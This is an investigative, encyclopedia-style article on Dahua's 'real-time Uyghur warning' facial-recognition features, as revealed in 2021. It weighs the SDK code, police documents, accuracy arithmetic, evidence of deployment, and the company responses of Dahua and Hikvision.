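# Dahua's facial recognition alerts for Uyghurs, exposed in 2021

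## Xinjiang's camera networks and the official demand for Uyghur detection

Dahua Technology, a Chinese company, is the world's second-largest maker of surveillance cameras. In February 2021 the *Los Angeles Times* and IPVM, a US subscription publication that tests and investigates video surveillance products, reported on Dahua documents about police software with a "real-time Uyghur warning", which automatically notifies police when the software classifies a face on camera as Uyghur. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim Turkic people of about 11 million, most of whom live in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China. The documents date from 2019 and 2020. By then Chinese police had been asking suppliers for this kind of software for about two years, and Dahua had been building camera networks in Xinjiang for somewhat longer.

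### The campaign and the police database

The Chinese government sharply tightened its control over Xinjiang in late 2016. Human Rights Watch, in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), described what followed as mass arbitrary detention, forced political indoctrination and restrictions on movement and worship. It cited estimates that up to one million people were held in "political education" camps, out of 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in the region. The government calls its effort the "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism". It denies abusing rights and says the camps provide vocational training and combat extremism.

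The UN human rights office published its assessment of the allegations, OHCHR (2022), on 31 August 2022. It concluded that China's treatment of the Uyghurs and other Turkic minorities "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity", according to Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang* (2022). In August 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) found that mass surveillance and arbitrary detention were continuing, and its *World Report 2026; China* (2026) reported that several hundred thousand Uyghurs were unjustly imprisoned.

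Surveillance contributes to the detentions through a police data system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools information about people and flags some of them to officials. Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officers use with the platform, and the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse engineered it. Officers enter personal data in the app, including the colour of a person's car and their height in centimetres, and the system links the data to the person's national identity number. It then checks for behaviour it treats as abnormal, such as using a phone registered to someone else, using a lot of electricity, or leaving the home district without police permission. Each instance prompts an investigation, and some of the people flagged end up in the camps. Human Rights Watch had no login and saw no live data, so its findings cover what the app instructs officers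 to do but not how often they do it.

Most of the behaviour that the app flags as suspicious has no link to ethnicity or religion. The platform collects data on everyone in Xinjiang, partly through cameras with facial recognition. Much of the work of building and running these cameras went to two Hangzhou companies, Hikvision and Dahua.

### Dahua in Xinjiang

Fu Liquan founded Dahua in 2001 with colleagues from a state-owned electronics factory, and its shares have traded in Shenzhen since 2008. It has more than 23,000 employees and sells in over 180 countries and regions, according to the market research company Memoori. *Dahua's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan* (Setiwaldi, 2023), a briefing for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, reports that its revenue in 2021 was $5.1 billion, about half of Hikvision's. Fu held about a third of the shares in late 2022 and also heads the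 company's Communist Party committee. The state-owned telephone company China Mobile holds 8.8 per cent, and other state firms have small stakes. Dahua maintains that no government owns or controls it. The shareholdings support the claim about ownership. Hikvision's controlling shareholder, by contrast, is the state military contractor behind the Integrated Joint Operations Platform.

Dahua is privately owned, but it has won nearly $1 billion in state contracts in Xinjiang, according to *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), a report by IPVM's government director to an unofficial inquiry in London. Healy calls Dahua the largest surveillance supplier on record in the region. More than two thirds of the total comes from a $686 million contract in Yarkant county to build a surveillance network and run it for nine years before handing it to the authorities.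 That is $807 for each of the county's roughly 850,000 residents. The contract included a platform for sharing public video and a number of "convenience police stations", the small posts that stand on almost every corner of Xinjiang's major cities.

The contract was worth $686 million, but Dahua may have built much less than it called for. In its report for the third quarter of 2018, the company said the project was half built and temporarily halted. IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance* links the halt to a national crackdown on government debt.

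In 2017, Dahua and a local company, Leon Technology, won a smaller contract, worth $61 million, in Qiemo County. The tender covered police stations, data centres, checkpoints and mobile devices that log the MAC addresses of nearby phones and computers. A MAC address is a hardware number that a device gives out over Wi-Fi. If police log a phone while a camera films its owner, they can link the number to the face, then follow the phone when the face is out of view. That year Dahua also began an industrial park in Changji, near the regional capital, with centres for research and manufacturing. Local media said it would serve demand for technology for "ensuring stability in Xinjiang".

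IPVM looked for evidence that Dahua had directly supplied the camps or the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, and found none. The items that IPVM and Healy list from the Yarkant and Qiemo contracts do not include Uyghur detection. However, the contracts show that Dahua agreed to build and operate police camera networks in the region, which involved it more closely than selling cameras through a dealer would have.

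On 23 December 2024, Dahua told the Shenzhen stock exchange that it and its subsidiaries would terminate or exit five projects with local governments in Xinjiang, according to Reuters' *China’s Dahua Technology to exit projects in Xinjiang*. The local governments had awarded the projects in 2016 and 2017, and some were still in operation. Dahua mentioned disposing of assets and settling debts but gave no reason for the exits. Hikvision had also dropped contracts with five local governments earlier that month without explanation. Reuters did not report who would run Dahua's cameras afterwards.

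### Recognising a person and labelling a face

Two kinds of software can analyse the pictures from such networks. Face recognition matches a face to a known person. The program turns the face into numbers, compares them with the numbers for stored photographs and returns the closest match. Face attribute recognition estimates a trait, such as age, sex, a beard or ethnicity, without identifying the person, so it needs no stored photograph of the passer-by. Uyghur detection is face attribute recognition trained to label a face as Uyghur or not. The label may come with a confidence score. Healy cites a programmers' guide from the cloud company Kingsoft in which a sample face scored 48.7 per cent for Uyghur.

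Healy argues that a program that can match faces must be trained separately to sort them by ethnicity, so it is misleading to market ethnicity labels as an extension of face recognition, as makers often do. Healy estimates that training a program to detect Uyghurs takes thousands of pictures of Uyghur faces, which people have to collect and label by hand, probably over thousands of hours. The general point about training is sound, and it matters for judging the companies, because a company has to decide to build Uyghur detection or buy it from a firm that did.

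The two techniques also suit different police work. In Xinjiang the authorities keep data on everyone, and Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnic group, so an officer who matches a face to a name can already see whether the person is Uyghur. An ethnic label based on the face alone is most useful where police do not know whom they are looking for, such as a city in eastern China with few Uyghur residents. This is an inference from how the software works, but it is consistent with where the known requests came from.

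### What the police asked for

Chinese authorities issue detailed technical standards, which set the specifications in public tenders. In December 2017 IPVM found a draft standard for face recognition in video surveillance from the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry. The draft listed "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" under "face attribute recognition". According to Healy, the ministry never published the draft. IPVM had earlier said only that it could not find a final version.

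The draft required an accuracy of only 70 per cent. If one face in a thousand were Uyghur and the software labelled 70 per cent of faces in each group correctly, in 500,000 checks it would identify 350 of the 500 Uyghur faces. It would also wrongly label about 150,000 other faces as Uyghur, more than 400 for every correct match. Products on sale may have done far better than the minimum. IPVM expected serious errors, based on its tests of other video software.

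A national police standard that did come out in 2017, GA/T 1400.3-2017, is vaguer. It covers detection of "ethnicity" and "skin color" but names no group. Healy takes "ethnicity" as shorthand for Uyghur. Techdirt's *China Pushing Explicitly-Biased Facial Recognition Standards* points out that the standard refers only to China's 56 official ethnic groups, but a face recognition company called Bresee explained on its website that the ethnicity code was for tracking Uyghurs and Tibetans. Bresee's explanation deserves some weight because it belongs to the parent company of Uniview, one of the camera makers that IPVM says helped write the standard. The feature is formally a recommendation, but a supplier of the standards advises readers to treat "recommended" as mandatory.

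IPVM names Dahua as another co-author of the standard. Biometric Update's *China’s controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* reports that Dahua denied involvement in the standard as a whole. The company's emailed statement appears to have been narrower, judging by Asher-Schapiro's *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs*. Dahua called it "false" that it had helped draft standards for detecting individual ethnic groups, and said it had no part in "the database section of the document that mentions ethnic groups". This does not rule out Dahua having worked on other sections.

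A standard is weak evidence of what cameras do. Greg Walton, who studies live Chinese police databases at the Canadian think tank SecDev, told Asher-Schapiro that the standards show what the government would like to collect. Many of the databases have fields for details like race and skin colour, he said, but officers do not always fill them in.

The *New York Times* published better evidence of use in April 2019. Its reporter Paul Mozur drew on five people with direct knowledge of the systems, and on police databases, procurement documents and advertising. The authorities in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, ran a system that checked 500,000 times in one month whether residents were Uyghurs, according to The China Project's summary of the findings, *‘Automated racism’*. Police also used the technology in the wealthy eastern cities of Hangzhou and Wenzhou and across the coastal province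 of Fujian. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought it since the start of 2018. The ministry did not respond to the newspaper's faxed questions, Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported.

The Sanmenxia figure is the clearest sign that someone had used Uyghur detection on the public. It is a count of checks, so it may include the same person many times. The newspaper named five companies as having worked on the technology, and Dahua was not among them.

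Later in 2019 IPVM published a list of 12 government projects that required Uyghur detection, all of them outside Xinjiang. At least seven of the buyers were police departments, including the provincial force in Gansu and the branch for Beijing's Chaoyang district. The intermediate court in Yulin, a city in the southern region of Guangxi, wanted a system that could tell Uyghurs from the Han majority. In Suqian, in the eastern province of Jiangsu, a project to refit older housing compounds required cameras that could analyse passers-by for age, gender, glasses and whether they were Uyghur. IPVM could not tell from the tenders who supplied the software, and a tender alone does not prove that the buyer got what it asked for.

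Official demand for Uyghur detection continued after the bad publicity. In December 2022, Chengmai County, on the southern island of Hainan, awarded a $6 million contract for Hikvision equipment that included Uyghur detection, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023).

More recent evidence is thinner. In 2026 the Washington research group C4ADS searched more than 300,000 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Its search terms, taken from the language of the records, included "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm", according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). That phrase covers every minority. The group flagged 368 Xinjiang contracts as probable digital surveillance, and 55 of them listed police as the buyer, according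 to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026). C4ADS warned that the most sensitive contracts may never appear on government websites.

### IPVM and its critics

IPVM revealed much of this evidence and the Dahua documents, so its reliability matters. John Honovich founded it in 2008 after leaving the surveillance industry, disillusioned by marketing he considered overstated. It takes no advertising from manufacturers and is funded by subscriptions, reporting more than 10,000 subscriptions in January 2020. Its staff test cameras and software at a site in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania. For its work on China, they search for tenders, standards, patents and technical manuals, several of which companies had left on their own websites.

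Hikvision accused IPVM in 2021 of "unethical hacking" of its cameras and of publishing "misleading blog stories", and China's foreign ministry dismissed IPVM's work on Huawei as "slander". In 2024 Evolv, a Massachusetts maker of weapons scanners that US regulators were then investigating, called IPVM a biased tabloid. These critics all had something to lose from the coverage, but IPVM is not neutral either. It campaigns on the subject, and one of its headlines reads "Dahua Racist Uyghur Tracking Revealed". Its evidence is strongest where it publishes the original document, because others can then check the Chinese wording, and weaker where it infers how a police force used a product.

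The Chinese government blocked IPVM's website in October 2018. On 4 March 2025 its commerce ministry added IPVM and 14 other US organisations to an export control list, which bars Chinese firms from selling them goods with both civilian and military uses.

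## How Dahua's software labelled a face Uyghur and warned police

The first public evidence that Dahua's products had a label for Uyghurs came in November 2020, three months before the reports on police warnings. Serge Bazanski, a software security engineer, found it in Dahua's software development kit (SDK). Dahua publishes this package of code and manuals so that other programmers can write software for its devices, including software that collects pictures and data from its cameras.

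### The code

Devices and programs exchange many kinds of information as numbers, and both sides have to agree on what each number means. An SDK therefore includes lists of fixed values. One list in Dahua's kit has the Chinese word for "ethnicity" above it and four entries, which Santilli, in *EM_NATION_TYPE_UYGUR*, reproduces in full:

| Value | Name in the code | Chinese note, translated |
|---|---|---|
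| 0 | `EM_NATION_TYPE_UNKNOWN` | Unknown |
| 1 | `EM_NATION_TYPE_UYGUR` | Uyghur (Xinjiang) |
| 2 | `EM_NATION_TYPE_OTHER` | Other |
| 3 | `EM_NATION_TYPE_UNIDENTIFIED` | Not identified by the device |

A program that receives the value 1 in this field can display the face as Uyghur, store it under that label or act on it. The value 2 covers everyone else, including the Han majority. The note beside the value 3 suggests that a device such as a camera or recorder does the classifying. The list only assigns numbers to labels. It does not include the software that examines the face, or show which devices have that software or how well it works.

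Uyghurs are the only ethnic group on the list, which includes no explanation for this. A list meant to describe China's population would have needed 56 entries, one for each officially recognised ethnic group. The most likely reason for listing only Uyghurs is that police customers wanted to know about them and no one else. The police ministry's 2017 draft standard also separated Uyghurs from everyone else, and several tenders included the same request.

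Bazanski did not think the entry was a leftover or a placeholder. Programmers tend to set these kits "in stone", he told Borak for *Chinese surveillance giant expanding in the US attracts scrutiny*, a report in the *South China Morning Post*, and "you don't put things there accidentally or just in case". His point is reasonable, because outsiders build their own programs around the numbers, and a later change can break those programs. The entry is good evidence that Dahua meant some device to report the label, but weaker evidence that a device on sale already did.

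Sources differ on where the code was. The Los Angeles Times' *Major camera company can sort people by race* reports that Dahua posted it on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Borak places it on Dahua's own website, as does Chinascope's *Evidence shows that Dahua Technology Is behind Xinjiang’s Surveillance Network*, which summarises a Voice of America report. Santilli, whose personal website is openly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, downloaded the kit from Dahua's site and found the list in it. The download's name ends in 200407, probably for 7 April 2020. Santilli considers the GitHub copy "likely" unofficial. The simplest explanation is that Dahua published the kit on its website and someone else copied it to GitHub. Dahua took the file down soon after the discovery.

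Healy describes the kit a little differently, saying it lists "Ethnicity Recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" among its functions. That is the wording of the draft police standard. Healy may have confused the standard with the kit, so the four-entry list is safer evidence.

### The documents of February 2021

On 9 February 2021, IPVM and the *Los Angeles Times* published evidence that Dahua had connected a "Uyghur" label for faces to a police alarm. IPVM had found the evidence in documents on Dahua's product support website and gave screenshots to the newspaper.

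The earliest evidence is an internal test report from March 2019. According to Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*, the report includes a warning for "non-local Uyghurs" and records that the feature passed. This is stronger evidence than the SDK, because Dahua's testers must have had software to run. But the pass doesn't show how often the software made mistakes, and may mean only that a warning appeared when the testers expected one. Huawei also recorded a pass for a "Uyghur alarm" in 2018, and later told IPVM, in *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), that the software had seen no real-world use.

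The next document, from December 2019, is about Heart of City, Dahua's "smart city" platform, which includes software for police. According to Healy, it lists "real-time Uyghur warnings" as a platform feature. A Heart of City document from March 2020 contains the same phrase, so Dahua was still describing the function to users a year after the test.

The screenshots show that the warning works only with equipment that can "support reporting Uighur attributes", so a police force could not get it from just any camera. They also show that the service for police can sort the faces it detects into "similar or same passerby photos", according to the Los Angeles Times, which would let an officer gather several sightings of one person without knowing the person's name.

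One category in the documents is "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations". Healy places it in the March 2020 Heart of City document, while the *Los Angeles Times* places it in a guide for a different Dahua policing tool. Biometric Update says the category came under the heading "police data". The criteria are not public. IPVM suggests they may include a full beard, owning knives or going to a mosque, but it bases this on reports about how the authorities judge Uyghurs in general.

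A camera cannot detect a hidden inclination the way it might detect a beard, so the category more likely refers to a list of named people whom the police already suspect and whom the software would find by face recognition. The heading "police data" fits this reading. If so, Dahua provided a field for recording suspicions that came from the police.

### The race filter in SmartPSS

The *Los Angeles Times* also reported on SmartPSS, a Dahua program that ordinary customers use to look through their camera footage. Some users could filter by "race", as well as by age, gender, beards and face masks. They could apply the filters to old footage or use them to focus future recordings on people who matched.

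Daniel Lewkovitz, chief executive of the Australian security company Calamity Monitoring, came across the filter while searching footage to help police with a criminal case. He was "absolutely appalled" and told senior managers to move away from Dahua.

An archived copy of Dahua's SDK has a matching list of values: 0 for unknown, 1 for `NODISTI` (presumably "not distinguished"), 2 for yellow, 3 for black and 4 for white. This list is separate from the one for ethnicity and has no entry for Uyghurs, so the filter is not evidence that Dahua sold Uyghur detection in Australia. It does show that Dahua put a racial sorting function into software that a customer outside China had installed, whereas the evidence for the Uyghur warning comes only from documents.

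### From the camera to the police

No published document describes every step between a camera capturing a face in the street and an officer seeing an alert. Most of the steps can be pieced together from the SDK and the police documents, but the middle ones require some guesswork.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. A camera films a passer-by. | Documented. Healy describes a Dahua camera as the starting point. |
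| 2. Software finds a face in the picture. | Documented. The police service categorises every face it detects. |
| 3. Software estimates whether the face is Uyghur. | Documented as a function. That the camera or recorder does this is an inference from the SDK. |
| 4. The device sends the label to the police platform. | Documented as an equipment requirement. That the label travels as the SDK's value 1 is an inference. |
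| 5. The platform checks the label against a rule, such as "Uyghur" or "non-local Uyghur". | Inferred from the names of the two warnings. |
| 6. The platform notifies the police. | Documented as a function. Who receives the notice, and what it contains, is unknown. |

A warning for "non-local" Uyghurs seems to need a register of residents as well as facial recognition. A face may give the software some basis for estimating ethnicity, but none for working out where a person lives.

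The platform could match the face to a named person and look up the address, but it could then look up the ethnic group too, making the camera's label unnecessary. Alternatively, it could search for the face among registered local residents and raise a warning when the camera labels the face Uyghur and the search finds no match. The second design makes better use of the label, but it would also flag Han visitors mislabelled as Uyghur, since they would be missing from the local register too. It is unknown which design, if either, Dahua used.

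Chinese police have wanted alerts of this kind. In January 2022 the counter-terrorism department of the Hangzhou police invited bids for a system whose functions would include detecting "unregistered" members of "sensitive populations" from their activities and movements. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* takes this to mean mainly Uyghurs staying in hotels or flats without police permission. The system was to use data the police already held, and they have automatic access to hotel check-ins. Dahua had no part in the project, but it shows how police could combine an ethnic label with information about where a person is staying.

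Dahua's warning, as its documents describe it, would apply to any stranger the software labelled Uyghur. Some other alerts in Xinjiang target a known person and need no ethnic label. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* describes a woman called Vera, whom the authorities in Kuytun released from "re-education" on condition that she stay in the town. She came to understand that face recognition cameras at stations and shopping streets could identify her and alert police contractors if she went out of bounds.

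### How many warnings would be right

The reliability of a warning depends heavily on how many of the people passing the camera are Uyghur. As an illustration, suppose that 10,000 people walk past a camera in an eastern Chinese city, 10 of them are Uyghurs, and the software is right 90 per cent of the time for both groups, rather than the 70 per cent in the draft police standard. Hikvision specified a minimum accuracy of 90 per cent for a camera with Uyghur detection, which IPVM found in 2019.

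The software correctly labels 9 of the 10 Uyghurs. It also wrongly labels 10 per cent of the other 9,990 people, or 999, as Uyghur. The police receive 1,008 warnings, and fewer than one in a hundred is right.

Xinjiang has more than 25 million people, according to Biometric Update, and most of China's 11 million Uyghurs live there, so they make up at most about 44 per cent of its population. At that share, 4,400 of every 10,000 people passing a camera there would be Uyghurs, and the same software would give 3,960 correct warnings and 560 false ones.

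| | Uyghurs among 10,000 passers-by | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern city | 10 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| Xinjiang | 4,400 | 3,960 | 560 | 88% |

The warnings are far more reliable in Xinjiang but close to useless there, because nearly half of all people set one off. In the eastern city, police would learn something new from a correct warning, but they would have to check about 112 people to find one Uyghur. For half the warnings there to be right, the software could mislabel only about one in 1,100 people who are not Uyghur.

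The function could still be useful to the police. Officers could use it at a hotel entrance, where few people pass, or raise the confidence score needed for a warning and accept that they would miss more Uyghurs. They could also add a second condition, such as "non-local", which would cut the number of warnings even in Xinjiang. Or they may tolerate false alarms, since most of the harm falls on the people they stop.

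Even without a warning, the label is also useful for searching stored footage. Healy cites a 2019 patent application by SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company, that gives the example of searching for a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard. Combining several conditions narrows the results, and an officer can discard wrong matches without hurrying.

### Published tests of accuracy

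A success rate of 90 per cent is within the range found in academic tests from 2016 to 2019, which runs from 75 to 99 per cent. The highest figure comes from a 2016 test that sorted faces into Han, Uyghur and non-Chinese. *DeepEthnic* (Huri, David and Netanyahu, 2019), a paper on classifying faces by ethnic group, gives the test's average success rate as 99 per cent. An average over three groups doesn't show how often the software labelled a Han face as Uyghur, which is the error that matters here. Even if the software were right 99 per cent of the time for each group, the eastern city in the example would still get about ten false warnings for every correct one.

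A 2018 study did worse with harder comparisons. Its researchers photographed 300 students aged 18 to 22 at a university in Dalian, 100 each from the Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean minorities, with controlled pose and lighting. The best result was 78 per cent, using the area around the eyes, nose and mouth, according to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*. The study included no Han students, so it did not test the distinction Chinese police mostly care about. Curtin University in Australia, where one of the researchers worked, later found that he had not obtained informed consent. Coda Story found no evidence that police or surveillance companies had directly applied the study's conclusions.

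In *The Research of Chinese Ethnical Face Recognition Based on Deep Learning*, Zhao, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used Han, Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian faces. Their program reached an average precision of 75 per cent, and they claimed success only in "some constrained environments".

The choice of groups probably explains part of the spread. Huri and colleagues describe an older method from 2010 that was 99.1 per cent accurate when distinguishing only between African and Caucasian faces. When its developers added three more groups, its accuracy was 74.2 per cent for Asian faces and 6.9 per cent for Indian ones. Huri and colleagues also warn that some of the older methods may not work as well outside the laboratory, where pose, age and lighting vary more.

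None of these researchers tested Dahua's software. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2019, so the figures are a poor guide to what police could buy today. But they do not support the idea that most of Dahua's warnings in 2019 and 2020 would have been right in a city with few Uyghurs.

### Whether police used the warnings

The *Los Angeles Times* wrote that it was unclear whether the features had "been deployed in real-world applications". Biometric Update, covering the same documents, wrote that Dahua's systems "sent" warnings to Chinese police, but then described what the system "would" do. The newspaper's caution is better founded, because the documents describe a product and a test. Neither outlet reported a log of warnings, a police order for the function or an account from an officer who had used it.

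Evidence of that kind does exist for Hikvision's cameras. In 2022 IPVM analysed the Xinjiang Police Files, data leaked from police bureaus in the region. According to Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022), IPVM found that footage from Hikvision equipment had led to the detention of particular Uyghurs, and in some cases it could identify the cameras by serial number. These findings do not show that an ethnic label triggered the detentions.

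No police force is confirmed to have used Dahua's warning, but the closest candidate is in the company's home city, Hangzhou. Dahua (2019) claimed in a leaflet that its Heart of City platform had helped police in the city's Jianggan district since 2016, with less crime and more solved cases. The *New York Times* reported the same year that Hangzhou police were using face recognition to target Uyghurs. These two sources do not establish that the police used Dahua's warning. The leaflet describes the platform as a whole, which was in use three years before Dahua tested the "non-local" warning, and the newspaper did not name Dahua among the companies behind the technology.

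Some later claims that Uyghur detection was in use are stronger than their evidence. In 2019 IPVM published a list of 12 government projects that required it. A year later IPVM referred to a dozen police departments "deploying" it, and Chinascope, summarising Voice of America, said more than a dozen police units had "installed" it. If these statements are based on the 2019 list, as the numbers suggest, they misreport a requirement as an installation and all the buyers as police departments, although one was a court and another a paramilitary unit in Qingdao.

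In a 2023 briefing in the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Surveillance Tech Series*, Setiwaldi writes that camera networks "are configured to send alerts to police" when they detect Uyghurs, and then cites Dahua's phrase "real-time Uyghur warnings". The phrase is evidence that Dahua offered such a function, but not that anyone configured a network to use it.

The best recent evidence of working alerts comes from Xuhui, a central district of Shanghai. In May 2024 IPVM reported that the district had implemented Uyghur detection across thousands of cameras and equipped 14 police stations with it (reposted in Turkistan Press' *Shanghai launches new Uyghur Ethnicity detection*, 2024). Officers could receive alerts and search stored results. Uyghur was the only ethnicity named in the project documents, although the area had "nearly no Uyghurs".

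A month later Table.Media's *How Shanghai uses AI cameras to monitor and track Uyghurs* (2024) reported, more cautiously, that the authorities "plan to procure" such software. The German outlet had obtained five police tenders, from Shanghai, Chengdu and places in Zhejiang province, the latest dated 2023. All five called for Uyghur detection with an alert function, according to the Indian news agency ANI, and the Xuhui tender covered 3,700 cameras.

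The district expected to capture 25.9 million faces a day. If the software wrongly labelled one per cent of them as Uyghur, it would produce about 259,000 false labels daily, or 18,500 for each of the 14 stations. Either the software in Xuhui is far more accurate than the software in the published tests from 2016 to 2019, or the police cannot be following up every alert. Neither the reposted version of IPVM's report nor ANI's account names the company that made the Xuhui software.

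## How Dahua, Hikvision and Huawei answered the findings

Dahua, Hikvision and Huawei all took documents about Uyghur detection off their websites after outsiders found them. None has acknowledged supplying police with software that singles out Uyghurs. Their answers otherwise differ, and each company's answer changed over time.

### Dahua

Dahua first responded in November 2020, when Borak asked about the Uyghur label in its SDK. The company replied by email that it "does not sell products that feature [an] ethnicity-focused recognition function", and it put updated code on its website. In this reply about what it was selling at the time, Dahua didn't say whether it had built such a function or sold one earlier, or why the programmers had given Uyghurs a separate value.

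Dahua did not respond to repeated questions from the Los Angeles Times before the reports of February 2021. Afterwards, according to Setiwaldi, it said that it "does not provide products and services for ethnicity detection in such regional markets". Setiwaldi dates this statement to 2021 in the text but 2020 in a footnote. The 2021 date is almost certainly right, because Healy lists an IPVM rebuttal of Dahua's response dated 11 February 2021.

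The words "in such regional markets" limit Dahua's denial. If Dahua meant Xinjiang, the denial does not cover the rest of China, where all 12 projects that IPVM listed in 2019 were located. If it meant countries outside China, the denial does not cover Chinese police forces.

In October 2022, Maye and Rollet reported for IPVM, in *Dahua Race and Skin Color Analytic Cameras*, that the specifications of four Dahua camera models included "race", "skin color" and "Xinjiang/Tibet" as facial attributes. "Xinjiang/Tibet" presumably meant Uyghur and Tibetan faces.

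This time Dahua accepted that the text was genuine. It said it was "deeply troubled and concerned" and thanked IPVM for pointing out the "error", according to Biometric Update's *Surprises in China's ongoing biometric surveillance of its Uyghurs*. Setiwaldi reports that Dahua also called the material "outdated". The explanations differ, because "outdated" implies that the material was once accurate.

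Ten days after IPVM's report, Dahua posted *How Dahua Approaches Facial Recognition Technology* on its US website, giving an account that partly matched the second explanation. Setiwaldi dates the post to 27 October 2022. The post distinguished software that recognises generic things, such as glasses or a motorcycle, from software that infers a person's attributes or behaviour. Dahua wrote that collecting features such as skin colour and ethnicity could in theory make artificial intelligence more accurate, and that "our engineers did conduct related research in the past". But it said it had never provided the attribute software to any customer "for the purpose of racial or ethnic identification".

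Dahua's phrase "related research" must mean research on skin colour, ethnicity and similar traits, because the previous sentence is about collecting them. Dahua therefore admitted that its engineers had worked on ethnicity, though not on Uyghurs in particular.

Dahua's denial depends on the phrase about purpose. The phrase has an innocent explanation, since Dahua's definition of attribute software also covers contactless entry and phone unlocking, and a flat denial would have been absurd. But the phrase also means the denial does not rule out a police platform that Dahua supplied to fight crime and that happened to include an ethnic label.

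The admission fits the internal test of March 2019, if the work ended with that test, but it fits the later Heart of City documents less well because they list the warning as a feature.

Dahua said in *Questions on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022), updated on 9 December, that it had "never developed a product or solution designed to identify" a specific ethnic group. It then referred readers to the post in which it had admitted the research. Both statements can be true only if the research never became part of a product, but the Heart of City documents are evidence that it did.

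Dahua has been inconsistent about what it denies. In *Facial Recognition Technology*, a page for British customers, the company commits in one answer never to "develop" software that identifies a single ethnic group, and in the next never to "sell" it. In *Our Statement on Recent Media Reports* (2023) and its July 2023 *Fact Sheet*, Dahua denied only that it would "provide or sell" such technology.

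In an open letter urging Dahua's employees to resign, IPVM quotes another version of Dahua's denial, in which the company said it had not developed such software "for commercial use". IPVM concludes that Dahua must have developed it for the government, but that does not follow, since selling to a police force is also commercial. The letter's better argument is that a manufacturer that lists a function in its public documentation intends to deliver it.

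On 31 July 2023 IPVM reported that Dahua was selling cameras with skin colour analysis in Germany, France and the Netherlands. A Dahua programmers' guide listed yellow, black and white, the same three colours as the SDK. VOA's Mandarin service confirmed the list on Dahua's Chinese website (*Chinese surveillance firm selling cameras with 'skin color analytics'*, 2023). Dahua told IPVM that identifying general categories of skin colour was "a basic feature of a smart security solution", and did not call the analysis an error.

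Nine months earlier, skin colour had been part of the listing that Dahua called an error, and its October post had mentioned skin colour together with ethnicity. Dahua now grouped skin colour with height, weight and hair colour. It also said the function was consistent with its promise not to target "any single" racial or ethnic group. That standard permits software that sorts everyone by skin colour but rules out the SDK's list, which names only Uyghurs. The three colour labels, like the race filter in SmartPSS, cannot single out Uyghurs.

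IPVM's *Dahua Specifies Uyghur Man Whose Religion is Islam In Community Security API* reports that a programmers' guide for a Dahua residential security platform does mention Uyghurs. Religion, like "hidden terrorist inclinations", more likely comes from a stored record of a known person than from face attribute recognition.

### Hikvision

Hikvision has admitted more than Dahua about what it once offered. According to Healy, Hikvision inadvertently showed software at the 2018 AI Cloud World Summit that labelled people as "ethnic minority", without naming a group. In April 2019 the *New York Times* cited an unnamed person who said Hikvision had begun phasing out minority recognition in 2018.

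That same month, Google indexed a page on Hikvision's Chinese website for a camera that could identify ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han". IPVM found it in November 2019. Hikvision declined to comment and deleted the page soon after IPVM asked about it. The page listed the same minimum accuracy, 90 per cent, for ethnicity, glasses, masks, caps and beards, which suggests a blanket specification more than a measured result.

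Hikvision gave its first direct answer to the Danish newspaper *Politiken* in June 2020, and IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* reproduces it. Hikvision said that its recognition function "was not focused on any single ethnic group" and that it had removed the function by updating the firmware, the software built into a device. IPVM reports that Hikvision later told the BBC that the details on the camera page "were incorrect" and that it had put them online "without appropriate review".

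These answers can both be true. Hikvision may have removed the function in 2018, and someone may have written the 2019 page from an old specification. "Such as Uyghurs, Han" can be read as two examples from a longer list, which would fit the claim that the function had no single target. But IPVM points out that Hikvision may have meant the "ethnic minority" label from 2018, in which case it could have kept the Uyghur label. Hikvision declined to clarify and gave *Politiken* no proof of the removal.

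The best evidence that Hikvision had not removed Uyghur detection is the Chengmai County contract of December 2022, five months after the company had again claimed to have stopped. IPVM obtained the 85-page contract, and one of its specialists told The China Project that Uyghur detection was part of a Hikvision product's "Standard Configuration". That wording suggests the feature came with the product and was not a special request.

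The China Project clarified in an update that the county did not award the contract directly to Hikvision. A reseller could have copied the equipment list from an old data sheet, and the contract does not show what the delivered cameras could do. Hikvision did not reply to IPVM about the contract.

Hikvision's police software also has a "personnel dictionary" with fields for ethnicity, religion and political status, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Police Utilise Tracking Feature In Hikvision Software*. As with Dahua's residential platform, the religion field suggests that people enter the data by hand, so the dictionary is weak evidence that Hikvision kept Uyghur detection.

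#### The Prosper review

Hikvision separately defends its work in Xinjiang on the basis of its intentions. In January 2019 it hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador-at-large for war crimes issues, who reviewed its five police projects there. IPVM puts their value at about $293 million. Hikvision did not publish the report, only one sentence of its conclusion, which it repeated in a statement (Hikvision, 2023): Prosper's team did not find that the company had taken on the projects "with the intent to knowingly engage in human rights abuses", or that it had knowingly committed any.

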